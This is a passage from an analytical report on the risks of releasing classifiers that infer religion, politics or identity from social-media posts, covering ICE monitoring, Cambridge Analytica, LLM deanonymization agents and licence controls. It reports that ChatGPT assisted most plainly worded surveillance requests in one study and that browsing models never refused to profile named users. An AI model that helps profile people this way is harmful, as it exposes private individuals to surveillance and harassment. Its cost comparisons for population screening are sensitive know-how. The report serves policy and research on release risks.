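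The lists also leave out the systems' error rates, which matter especially when predicting violence because it is so rare. If one in 10,000 people who criticise ICE online would ever attack an officer, a classifier that was 90 percent accurate, as in the earlier police example, would flag about 1,100 harmless critics for each attacker it found. Analysts would have to look into these critics' lives before they could rule many of them out.

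### No known case of open research code

No public record shows ICE using an open research classifier. The contracts and news reports name commercial products: Zignal, Barbaricum's services, and earlier systems such as Giant Oak's GOST. 404 Media found in user guides and procurement records that DHS had used GOST since 2014 and that ICE had paid Giant Oak more than $10 million since 2017.

This absence is weak evidence that ICE doesn't use such code. ICE (2023) set out its requirements for ShadowDragon's commercial tool SocialNet in a work statement that civil-liberties lawyers obtained. The agency wanted to analyse sentiment, network connections and "key influencers", but it blacked out one list of required capabilities before releasing the document. Companies also build commercial software from free components and rarely tell customers which ones. One of these products could therefore include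 a research model that no contract names.

The available record still suggests that a large agency has little need to download a classifier from a university. It can buy a finished product that comes with a data feed, support staff and a vendor to hold responsible. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a Politico report that ICE was looking to spend more than $300 million on social-media monitoring, face recognition, licence-plate readers and services that find where people live and work. Free code would matter more to a small police department or a poorer government, whose purchases attract much less scrutiny.

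### From a post to a visit

One case in the investigation by the *Monitor* and Berkeley reached the last step. In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a New York content creator, while she worked at a polling site. They gave her a written warning about a post that named the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete the post and sign the warning. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies, and Maxwell reports no charge against her.

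The case shows that she was identified and that action followed, but not that software selected her. A search for the agent's name or a tip from another user would have led to the post. Platforms can also supply the identity behind an account. *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'*, posted by the Drudge Retort user lamplighter (2026), quotes the *Monitor* as reporting that the federal government has ordered companies to reveal users' identities in hundreds of cases.

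ICE says it monitors social media to protect its employees, and some posts do threaten them. But searching for threats doesn't require a weekly count of negative opinions. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil-liberties group, argues in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* that ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes.

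US agencies have monitored lawful opinion before. Common Dreams (2019) reports that during Trump's first term, Homeland Security Investigations compiled and shared a spreadsheet of New York demonstrations labelled "Anti-Trump Protests", and border officials used Facebook data to compile dossiers on lawyers, journalists and advocates. Neither effort required a classifier. Homeland Security Investigations once hoped to predict from posts whether a traveller would be a "positively contributing member of society", but according to the Brennan Center, it later expected its staff to do the monitoring by hand.

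The government can punish noncitizens more easily for what they post because it can refuse or revoke a visa without bringing a criminal charge. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a March 2025 instruction to review the social media of all student-visa applicants for terrorism-related grounds for refusal, and another from September 2025 about noncitizens' speech on the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Unions have sued over an alleged program that monitors noncitizens. A false label could lead to a visa refusal, and the applicant may never learn which post caused it.

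### Employers and insurers

Employers have paid for personality labels drawn from social media. In 2018, the US company Predictim offered parents a service that scanned a babysitter's posts and scored the sitter's risk of drug abuse, bullying and having a bad attitude. After the *Washington Post* reported on the service, Facebook and Twitter restricted Predictim's access to their data. Predictim used its own software, and nobody published the software's error rates.

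In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2020) tested whether employers act on sensitive attributes by sending equivalent applications from invented candidates to more than 4,000 US employers. Only a candidate's social-media profile revealed whether he was Muslim or Christian, or gay or straight. In more Republican areas, employers invited the Muslim candidate to interviews less often than the Christian one. The experiment found no such difference between the gay and straight candidates. The profiles stated these traits openly, so an employer who learned them from a classifier might react differently, perhaps because the label seemed less certain. Still, an employer could plausibly use a released classifier to discriminate, and an applicant would struggle to prove it.

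The evidence on insurers is more limited. In 2016, the British car insurer Admiral planned to offer young drivers discounts based on personality traits inferred from their Facebook posts. It would have treated short, concrete sentences as a sign of conscientiousness and heavy use of exclamation marks as a sign of overconfidence. Facebook blocked the product just before its launch. The idea that insurers secretly infer illnesses from posts and raise premiums remains speculative.

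### Cambridge Analytica

The most famous case involves political campaigns. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that grew out of the British company SCL, worked for Republican candidates in the United States. In 2014, SCL became interested in a finding that Kosinski and colleagues had published the year before, that Facebook Likes predict personality. After talks about working with the researchers behind that study's myPersonality application failed, Aleksandr Kogan, another psychologist at Cambridge University, agreed to build something similar through his own company.

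Kogan paid people to take a personality test through a Facebook app. About 270,000 did so, and the app collected their Likes along with data on their friends, as Facebook then allowed. Facebook estimated that this exposed the data of up to 87 million people, nearly all of them friends of people who took the test. Kogan could train a model on the test-takers to predict personality from Likes, then apply it to their friends. He gave SCL personality scores for Americans, and the firm matched them with voter records.

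The firm therefore had the published idea and an academic with the skill to repeat the work, but nobody has shown that it obtained the myPersonality data or the original trained models. Even if Kosinski and colleagues had kept their code and data private, Kogan could still have done what he did, because the paper explained the method and Facebook supplied the data.

In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users, because the app had told them it wouldn't collect identifying information. The UK Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm mostly used well-known methods and common technology, and that its staff had privately doubted some of its claims to clients. She found that the firm had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum. Neither authority measured whether the personality scores changed any votes. Kogan has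 said the scores were far more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than all five right, though by then he had good reason to play down his work.

Later research gives some reason to doubt that detailed profiles win many votes. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) used survey experiments to find which messages persuaded which kinds of people. Matching messages to the audience could make them considerably more persuasive, but targeting by more than one trait added no detectable benefit.

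A campaign can also do harm by discouraging people from voting, even if it changes no one's mind. Channel 4 News, a British broadcaster, reported in 2020 that a database from Trump's 2016 campaign placed 3.5 million Black Americans in a group called "Deterrence", meaning people the campaign hoped would stay at home. The campaign denied trying to suppress votes. Political profiling of individuals is documented, and if the report is right, so is labeling people in order to keep them from voting. The claim that personality prediction swung an election is speculative.

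### Harassers

Harassers can find targets without inference software. After Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, the anonymous operators of a website collected the names, employers and posts of people they accused of celebrating his death. Volunteers selected these people by hand. Reuters later counted more than 600 Americans who had lost their jobs or faced other punishment over their comments, though by no means all of them because of that website.

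A classifier would remove the need for volunteers, and it could also find people who had said nothing provocative but whose posts suggested a religion or sexuality that the harassers disliked. Some tools already label individuals for a wide audience, such as Shinigami Eyes, a browser extension that colours the names of accounts marked as friendly or hostile to transgender people. No well-documented harassment campaign is known to have used a released research classifier to choose its victims. Such use is plausible but would be hard to detect, because people who receive threats rarely learn how the sender found them.

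### Who uses a public classifier?

The operator of a hosted classifier can log its use, and one operator's records are available for study. They come from Botometer, a free Indiana University service that estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be a bot, meaning partly or fully automated. Being a bot isn't a sensitive attribute, but Botometer worked much like the classifiers that infer one. It took an account name, fetched recent posts and contacts, computed about a thousand features and returned a score.

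*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed the tool's logs from September 2020 to June 2023, which contain about 251 million queries on 99 million accounts. Of the 219,414 requesters, 4,280 had made more than 500 queries on at least one day. These 2 percent made 97.5 percent of all queries, an average of roughly 57,000 each.

Elmas then removed another 76,201 requesters who had sent more than ten queries at a typical interval of less than ten seconds, too fast for a person to read the results. About 1.4 million queries remained, or 0.55 percent of the total. Most of the people who sent them appeared on only one day. A web page that invites the public to check a suspicious account may therefore get almost all its queries from users processing long lists.

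The logs don't record what the lists were for. Elmas attributes the bulk traffic to researchers and developers, which is reasonable for a well-known academic tool, but a government screening a million accounts would leave the same trace as a political scientist sampling a million. One requester may also represent a whole team, or an app with many users, so use could be less concentrated among actual people than it looks.

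The small remainder better reflects ordinary curiosity. The accounts people checked individually were more likely than others to mention politics or cryptocurrency. In October 2022, Elon Musk blamed a "bot attack" for the result of his online poll about peace in Ukraine, and later that month groups of users checked Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts. When many people checked an account that was mainly arguing in replies, it tended to score as less bot-like than other targets, which suggests that these accounts often belonged to humans. People seem to use Botometer partly on those they disagree with, although Elmas notes that its users may simply come across more political accounts.

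The study also found that, by August 2026, Twitter (now X) had suspended 22.3 percent of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9 percent of all checked accounts. These accounts may have been more likely to be bots, or the people who checked them may also have reported them. The logs record the scores but not what users did afterward.

Botometer stopped working in 2023 because Twitter restricted access to its programming interface, not because of misuse. The service needed fresh data from Twitter for each query, and its use fell from about 520 individual checks a day in June to zero by early July. The Indiana team revived it in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides only past scores. A platform can therefore stop a popular classifier within weeks, including its legitimate uses, if the classifier depends on the platform for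 data.

### Being watched changes what people say

Surveillance can also affect people whom no classifier flags, if they keep quiet to avoid attention. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *Social Media Monitoring* that people may fear questioning at the border or an entry in a police database, but it gives no measurements. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't write.

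*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used reading as a proxy for speech, comparing monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Views fell abruptly, by around 20 to 30 percent depending on the calculation, and articles on other subjects didn't show the same drop. Some other event may have contributed to the fall. The study is also only indirect evidence about speech, because reading an encyclopedia is more private than posting.

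In an experiment with 255 US adults, Stoycheff (2016, *Under Surveillance*) showed a randomly chosen group a reminder that the government might monitor their online activity. She then showed all participants an invented Facebook post about US air strikes and asked whether they would comment on, share or like it. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought surveillance was justified and believed they held a minority opinion. People who firmly opposed surveillance showed no such change. The sample was small, and participants only said what they would do.

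Neither study involved attribute inference. Elmas describes one that did, an interactive simulation of AI profiling by Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026). In Elmas's account, even privacy-conscious participants could be profiled accurately, and the experience changed how much they said they would disclose in future, though this study too measured intentions rather than behaviour.

Evidence from actual repression is more mixed. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) examined more than 300 million tweets, along with Google searches, around the arrests of prominent Saudi critics. Those who had been imprisoned criticised the government less after their release, but their followers criticised it more, and some called for a change of regime. However, followers of a jailed critic are unusually committed, and they wouldn't include people who had stopped following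 political accounts out of fear.

In the passage of ICE's privacy assessment that lamplighter reposted, the only ways given to avoid monitoring are to post nothing or to limit who can see one's posts. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of DHS, told the *Monitor* that the monitoring "chills First Amendment-protected speech". No published study has yet measured how much less Americans say about ICE because of the monitoring.

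## Does releasing a classifier still matter when general-purpose AI can profile people?

Anyone can now sort social-media users by politics or religion without a user classifier, by pasting each person's posts into a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and asking what the person believes. Rostami and colleagues labelled their Bluesky users in much this way. One argument is that if a general-purpose model can infer the attribute, publishing a classifier gives a misuser almost no new ability.

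Whether releasing a classifier still matters depends on the added risk, meaning the harm people can do with the release minus the harm they could do without it. Releasing a dangerous tool adds little risk if everyone already has something as good. The added risk therefore depends on how well language models infer attributes compared with programs trained for the job, and on how much the models cost to run on a whole population.

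### What language models infer from ordinary posts

A 2023 study by Staab, Vero and colleagues, *Beyond Memorization*, made the argument plausible. They gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was right on its first guess about 85 percent of the time. The models used clues that an attentive reader might notice. For example, someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left lane to keep clear of the trams.

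Staab and colleagues estimated that profiling people with a language model costs about a hundredth as much as hiring human readers. Human readers also supplied the answers counted as correct, so the study shows that a model can match a careful person's inferences but can't show how often both were wrong.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but someone misusing a language model can still switch from inferring age to inferring religion just by changing the question. Hovy and Spruit had warned that a developer could make the same switch with a classifier, but that required new training data.

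A general-purpose model still needs source material to profile someone. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports that models without web access gave very little information about the people they were asked about. One of them, DeepSeek V3, produced an average of 2.9 facts and web addresses. The paper also found that with web search, a comprehensive profile of one person cost less than $3.

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tested models that fetch the posts themselves. They gave each model only an X username and asked for the owner's age group, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and a small downloadable model all tried to look the person up and never refused. A browsing model can therefore get round the restriction on Twitter's programming interface that stopped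 Botometer, at least for a modest number of public accounts.

Part of this evidence comes from invented users. Alizadeh and colleagues set up 48 accounts, but X suspended 21, leaving 27. GPT-4o had written the tweets and biographies to fit an assigned age, gender, class and political leaning. Asking GPT-4o to infer those traits therefore partly tests whether it can match text to the stereotypes it used to write it. Alizadeh and colleagues consider the results on these accounts a lower bound because the accounts were new and posted little, but this circularity tends to inflate the results.

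Their second group is more convincing: 1,384 real people who had shared their Twitter names and stated their own demographics in a 2018 survey. Alizadeh and colleagues call the models' accuracy "moderate to high". For age, that may not mean much. One of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so a program that always chose 25 to 64 would have been right for more than half the people.

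### A trained classifier against a general model

*The Neighborhood*, a study by Yu, Símon and Wilson that appeared at a 2026 conference on social media, also involved real people, though in an artificial setting. Its 262 participants spent at least five minutes posting, liking and following on an imitation social network where all the other users were AI-generated. Afterward, 218 of them received a report of what GPT-4o had inferred from their activity. GPT-4o's inferences matched the details participants had given the recruitment service 78 percent of the time for gender and 43 percent of the time for age group.

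About half the participants were men, so 78 percent is clearly better than guessing. The model may have read some answers instead of inferring them, since participants filled in a profile and some stated their region there. Others deliberately entered false details. Yu and colleagues think that likes and follows helped, because GPT-4o had scored slightly lower when it saw only single Reddit posts (76 percent for gender and 41 for age). But a rise of two points between different groups of people could easily be due to chance.

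The Reddit posts came from a pilot test, which bears more directly on the risk added by releasing a classifier because it compared GPT-4o with a trained one. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on about 3,000 labelled Reddit posts for each attribute. It classified gender correctly for 72 percent of posts, about the same as GPT-4o, and age for 66 percent, 25 percentage points more than GPT-4o.

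Yu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 700 posts and GPT-4o on only 100, but a 25-point gap is too large to attribute to the small sample. Part of the gap may exist because RoBERTa learned from its training examples which ages were most common in the dataset, information GPT-4o lacked. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Still, the result contradicts the claim that a general-purpose model can do everything a trained classifier can.

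Yu and colleagues nevertheless chose GPT-4o for their main study because it could guess attributes for which they had no labelled data and could explain its guesses. Someone intent on misuse might well make the same choice, giving up some accuracy on age to get guesses about health and religion as well.

### Clues spread over many posts

Someone who never states where they live may still reveal it through a combination of clues, such as a photo of a delivery receipt, a favourite snack shop and a station they pass every morning. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test for this kind of inference with 50 users, 500 posts and 1,569 images, all synthetic. They first studied real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote to see how people reveal personal information. They then used a language model to create users with hidden traits and scatter clues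 to those traits among the users' posts. In 63 percent of cases, the clues to a trait were spread over several posts.

Peng and colleagues didn't want to treat a correct guess of someone's country as equal to a correct guess of their street. They therefore scored each guess by how precise it was (*g*, from 0 to 1) and how sensitive the trait was for that user (*s*, from 1 to 5), and combined the two:

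exposure score = Σ(g · s) / Σs

Suppose a program gets a woman's city right but not her address, which earns a *g* of 0.5 on a trait with sensitivity 5. It also names her favourite sport exactly, which earns a *g* of 1 on a trait with sensitivity 1. Neither guess is wrong, but the exposure score is only (2.5 + 1)/6, or about 0.58.

Their own system, Argus, forms hypotheses about a user, looks for evidence in other posts and on the web, and drops the hypotheses it can't support. It scored 0.55, against 0.44 for a single AI agent that worked without this procedure, and gained most on traits whose clues were spread over several posts. The results show that careful checking helps, and a classifier that adds up word counts can't do such checking. In the earlier police example, a program like Argus could notice that the woman who keeps quoting the protesters' slogans is a journalist. The scores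 aren't accuracies, though, and they don't show how much real people expose, because someone planted every clue to be found.

### From a profile to a name

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models can often also identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. They tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised what each user had written and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent (a language model that can search the web and choose its own next step) then tried to identify the user.

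The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent. It gave a wrong name for 25 and declined to guess for nearly all the others, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding, and they have probably left more traces elsewhere. The researchers expect the agent to identify fewer people when accounts are harder, but to name the wrong person about as rarely. Even if they are right, its answers would be less reliable. If the agent correctly identified only 20 percent of more careful users and still gave a wrong name for 7 percent, about a quarter of the names it gave would be wrong.

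Other tests by the same team confirm that the difficulty of identifying people varies widely. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work and apparently got 9 right and 2 wrong. In another experiment, the researchers matched accounts against a fixed list of candidates instead of searching the web, and set the threshold so that 99 percent of matches were correct. They linked 45 percent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method, but linked only 2.8 percent of Reddit users' accounts across different film forums. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, the team extrapolates that the attack could succeed in 35 to 45 percent of cases with a million candidates, depending on the scenario.

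In December 2026, some of the same researchers published *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). They built an agent that investigates a named person using sources anyone can query, then writes a dossier. They found that it matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

In the Russian trade press article *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, Antipov (2026) reports that three private investigators in that comparison tried to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven consenting volunteers. They answered 55 percent correctly, spending about four hours per person at an average cost of $284. The agent did as well for $16 and reached 78 percent with $70 to spend. Seven volunteers is a very small sample, and the investigators could not interview anyone or visit a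 place, which is part of what clients normally pay them for.

In a larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers at roughly $100 each, and 89 of them read and rated theirs. Their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to find as much. They rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, but nearly all of them spotted at least one mistake. One dossier listed the family cat, which had a Facebook page, as the volunteer's sister. In 20 dossiers that were checked closely, about 3 percent of the statements were false. Few readers would suspect these errors in a 12,800-word document that is otherwise accurate.

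### What a fast first filter saves

These agents are cheap for a stalker with one victim, but expensive for someone who wants to investigate a whole population. A small classifier could screen the population first, so that the agents only have to investigate the people it flags.

The police example illustrates this with hypothetical figures. The police want to find 2,000 supporters of a banned movement among 100,000 users, and their classifier flags 11,600 people. At $1 to $4 a profile, using an agent to profile everyone would cost $100,000 to $400,000, while profiling only the flagged people would cost $11,600 to $46,400 but miss 200 supporters. Even if the agent never made a mistake, finding the first 1,800 supporters would cost about $6 to $26 each, and finding the other 200 by profiling everyone else would cost $442 to $1,768 each, so many police forces would settle for the 1,800.

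This calculation overstates the classifier's value. The $1 to $4 in the study by Lermen and colleagues is the cost of identifying someone, and an agent that only does this would name the 9,800 people wrongly included on the list as readily as the supporters. The police would first want to know who supports the movement, and they could use an ordinary language model to judge that from the posts, without searching the web.

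This costs far less. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and *Profiling for Pennies* gives a price of about $0.63 per million tokens for text sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each user has written 200 comments of 50 tokens, reading them all costs well under a cent per user, or about $630 for everyone. A thousand tokens of reasoning before each answer would add about $500. The table compares the options without the cost of reasoning.

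| Method | What it yields | All 100,000 users | The 11,600 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pera and Aiello's smaller model | A label for each comment | 39 hours on one old graphics card | Not needed |
| Language model reading posts | A label for each user | About $630 | About $73 |
| Agent of Lermen and colleagues | A name, or no answer | $100,000–$400,000 | $11,600–$46,400 |
| Agent of Paleka and colleagues | A full dossier | $10 million | $1.2 million |
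| Private investigators | Answers to set questions | $28 million | $3.3 million |

The police need a cheap filter before they pay for agents or investigators, and a language model can be that filter. Lermen and colleagues describe a similar setup, in which a cheaper language model picks the most likely match and a more expensive one verifies it. Using a free classifier instead would save the police a few hundred dollars for a population of 100,000.

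A released classifier would save a lot of money for anyone who wanted to monitor a large platform continuously. The software that ICE licensed from Zignal scans eight billion posts a day, according to Neowin. If each post were 50 tokens long, reading them all with Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost about $250,000 a day, or more than $90 million a year. Pera and Aiello's smaller model could keep up with the same stream on about 650 old graphics cards.

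An organisation that can watch a whole platform can also train its own classifier. It would need to find far fewer labelled users than it once would have, because a language model can label the examples. At the price above, labelling 5,000 users would cost about $30. The language model's mistakes would carry over into the new classifier, and someone would still have to check the results, but the organisation wouldn't need a university to release anything.

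### When a release adds risk

A released text classifier would add little to much of the misuse documented so far. A harasser with fifty targets, an employer with a shortlist or an official with a visa applicant can have a language model read each person's posts for next to nothing. The model's output also includes reasons, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive. Ready-made classifiers used to have the advantage of convenience, but most people now find it easier to ask a chatbot than to install research software.

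Providers of language models offer limited protection. Hosted assistants refuse only some surveillance requests, and no provider can refuse requests made to a downloaded model. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive help on 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. Refusals can work better in other areas. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) found that the safeguards of leading hosted models held up against romance scams, but that scammers could misuse medium-sized downloadable models at less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. If the same is true of profiling, stricter hosted assistants would lead some misusers to switch to downloadable models, which would still serve them better than research classifiers.

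Releasing a classifier adds more risk when it captures information that a language model lacks. A language model can link a mention of hook turns to Melbourne because people have written about them. It may not recognise the slang of a small persecuted group, particularly in a language with little text online. A classifier trained on posts by members of that group could identify others who use the slang. A classifier trained on network data can also use people's contacts, which a language model lacks if it is given only their posts.

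Publishing a list of real users with their labels also adds risk, however good language models become, because the list may include people who have since deleted everything that revealed the labeled attribute.

It is harder to judge whether releasing an agent matters. Lermen and colleagues didn't publish theirs, and neither did Paleka and colleagues, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the dossier study. Yet Lermen and colleagues also write that the ability to identify people "comes for free", because they simply gave leading agents a profile summary and asked who it was. If it is that easy, withholding the agent would hardly delay a competent programmer. It would still keep a finished tool from people who couldn't build one, and a harasser would most likely want a finished tool.

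General-purpose AI gives misusers an alternative to an older classifier, but it can also make the classifier more dangerous by helping them correct its output. Removing the false labels from a list like the police's used to require someone to read thousands of accounts. That labour protected the people on the list, including those listed by mistake. A language model can now do the reading for less than $100.

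The added risk of releasing a classifier therefore depends on the attribute, the people being profiled and the language models available at the time. When Wang and colleagues published M3 in 2019, nobody could get the same guesses by asking a chatbot. Developers can measure part of the added risk before release by running their classifier and a good downloadable language model on the same test users. If the two score equally well, publishing the classifier gives someone who wants to misuse it little beyond speed. If the classifier scores 25 points higher and the attribute is religion rather than age, publishing it would let strangers find people they would otherwise have missed.

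## Why is it hard to control a classifier after its code is released?

Developers who find that their classifier is much better than a language model at inferring religion have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can attach conditions to the software, share it only with people who apply, or keep it on their own server and answer queries. The more control they keep, the harder it generally is for other scientists to check their work.

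### Five ways to release a classifier

| Release | Who can run the tool | What the author can see | What the author can take back | Cost to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted code and weights | Anyone | At most, download counts | Nothing that people have already copied | None |
| Use-restricted licence | Anyone, though some uses break the licence | At most, download counts | The legal permission of someone who breaks the terms | Small |
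| Gated release | Approved applicants and anyone they give the files to | Who applied and for what stated purpose | Future access | Moderate, since checking requires the author's consent |
| Hosted service | Anyone the host admits | Every query | The whole service | High, since outsiders can't examine the model |
| Description only | People able to rebuild the tool | Nothing | Nothing | High, since a rebuilt tool may differ from the original |

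Most research code comes with a short standard licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that lets anyone use, change and pass on the software for any purpose. The Apache licence describes this permission as irrevocable, so developers who change their minds can stop offering the software but can't forbid existing users from running it. Releasing code this way serves science best. For example, Lupo and colleagues could show that the M3 model did badly on German users, because the developers' decision to publish it gave them access.

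A use-restricted licence limits only what people may legally do with the files, which remain just as public. With a gated release, people must apply and accept conditions before they can get the files.

A hosted service such as Botometer keeps the model's weights on its own server, but a user can still copy the model by submitting many accounts and training a new classifier on the results. If about 1,000 labelled accounts are enough for training, as they were for Cinus and colleagues, the queries wouldn't stand out, because other people also use the service to process long lists. The copy would have the original's errors as well as some new ones.

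Some researchers publish only a description of their tool, as Lermen and colleagues did with their deanonymization agent. Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) gives the example of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. Its developers published pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but withheld the working code to protect online poker.

A skilled reader may be able to rebuild a classifier from a description alone. In 2018, Kosinski and Wang reported that software could infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. According to Hagendorff, John Leuner repeated the study with new data the following year and confirmed its findings. Leuner kept the source of the data secret to protect gay people, but the replication had shown that others could rebuild such a tool.

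### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose a researcher publishes a religion classifier on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and deletes it a month later after learning that a militia has used it. Anyone who downloaded the files still has them. GitHub also lets users make public copies, called forks, which stay online when the original is deleted. Hagendorff gives the example of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its developers withdrew it shortly after its release in 2019, but people could still use it through various websites.

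The researcher can't find out who is still using the classifier, because a copy on someone's laptop can run offline and transmits no usage data to its author. OpenAI faced this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It released the model in four stages from February to November, looked for misuse along the way, and reported minimal evidence of it. Hagendorff doubts that this was reassuring, because OpenAI and its partners mostly monitored public online communities, where people who plan misuse in secret don't discuss it.

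Users can also change the classifier. Its weights already contain what the model has learned about how people write, so a militia can retrain it to find supporters of a rival party with a modest number of labelled accounts. Retraining changes the weights, so the researcher might not recognise that the new version is based on the original.

Even if every copy of the weights disappeared, the militia could train a replacement. The paper explains which features to use, the scripts automate the training, and the published labelled data supply the examples. Without that data, the militia would have to find users who have stated their religion, which would take longer but require no special skill.

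Withholding any of these parts can still delay misuse. The length of the delay depends on how hard the missing part is to replace. A large set of reliable labels for a small religious minority might take years to assemble, whereas a competent programmer can rewrite a short script in a day. It may also be far from certain that anyone else will build the tool. People who want to publish often say that someone else will build it if they don't, but Hagendorff replies that others "might do it with a certain likelihood".

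### Why an open-source licence can't forbid surveillance

If a developer adds a ban on surveillance to an ordinary open-source licence, the software is no longer open source in the usual sense, which follows the ten criteria in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). The fifth criterion rules out discrimination against any person or group, so the licence can't exclude the police. The sixth rules out restrictions on any "field of endeavor", so the licence can't exclude surveillance, whoever carries it out.

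The explanatory notes show that the drafters wanted to stop licences from excluding businesses, and their other example of a use that nobody may forbid is genetic research. The rule also helps harmless users. A typical program combines dozens of packages by different people, and if each author banned whatever they found objectionable, anyone who combined the packages would have to obey all the bans. A broad ban on surveillance might also stop a researcher from tracking hate speech or a journalist from analysing police officers' posts.

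The definition also conflicts with gating. Its first criterion lets anyone who receives the software give it away, so developers can choose who first receives an open-source classifier but cannot stop those people from passing it on. Its tenth criterion bars licences that require people to click "I agree".

### What a use-restricted licence adds

Developers willing to give up the open-source label can use a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). It lets people copy and adapt the software but prohibits specific uses, and it requires anyone who redistributes the software to include the same prohibitions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that such terms would be legally enforceable and would help establish norms while governments worked on legislation.

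*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12 percent of the licensed models, or some 79,000, had use restrictions, while 61.5 percent had ordinary open-source licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), which counted other software as well as models, found about 40,000 projects with use-restricted licences at the end of 2023. By then, their share among models had passed 20 percent. If the counts are comparable, use-restricted licences have grown in number but now make up a smaller share.

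People also drop many licence restrictions when they reuse models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into 140,000 GitHub projects. When developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 percent of cases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that people who adapted models on Hugging Face also often gave their versions looser licences than the originals had.

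Developers who drop a restriction from a research classifier's licence usually have no right to do so, and the original author could object. But the next person who downloads the software sees only a permissive licence. A company could then sell a surveillance product that contains the classifier and never learn that the author had forbidden this.

### Who would notice a breach, and who could sue?

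Software can check whether a program contains licensed code. McDuff and colleagues point out that such checks don't show what people do with the program, and that small academic teams may struggle to track how people use their work. If a police force ran a religion classifier on its own computers, the developer would probably learn of it only from a leak, a court file or a journalist.

McDuff and colleagues mention that some developers may try to make a model fail at forbidden tasks. This could work for a text generator that must not write malware, but it can't work for a user classifier, because the program does the same calculation whether a sociologist or the police run it.

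An author who discovered a breach could try a copyright claim. Copyright binds even people who never signed anything, because copying protected software without permission is an infringement. Open-source authors have won this way. In 2008, a US appeals court ruled on a licence for free model-railway software that required people to credit its authors. As Henderson and Lemley recount, the court held that the terms of such licences were "enforceable copyright conditions".

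A ban on surveillance would be harder to enforce under copyright law because it restricts what people do with a copy they already have, whereas crediting the authors is a condition for copying the software. In 2010, another appeals court ruled that breaking a term of use infringes copyright only if the term is connected to the owner's rights under copyright law. That case involved a program that played the game *World of Warcraft* automatically. The court treated the game's ban on such programs as a promise that the copyright owner could enforce only under contract law.

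Copyright might not cover a classifier's weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights probably lack protection because they are functional and because a training program, not a human author, produces them. Copyright is more likely to protect source code that a person wrote. Yet when McDuff and colleagues analysed 308 licences created with the team's online licence generator, they found the most restrictions on models, which copyright is least likely to protect, and the fewest on source code.

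A developer suing for breach of contract would have to show that the misuser had accepted the licence terms, which is difficult if the misuser got the classifier from someone who had removed them. A developer who gave the tool away also wouldn't have lost any money. The people profiled would suffer the harm, but they generally couldn't sue under the licence because they don't own the software and didn't agree to the contract. If the misuser were a US federal agency, the copyright owner could claim money but couldn't get a court to order the agency to stop.

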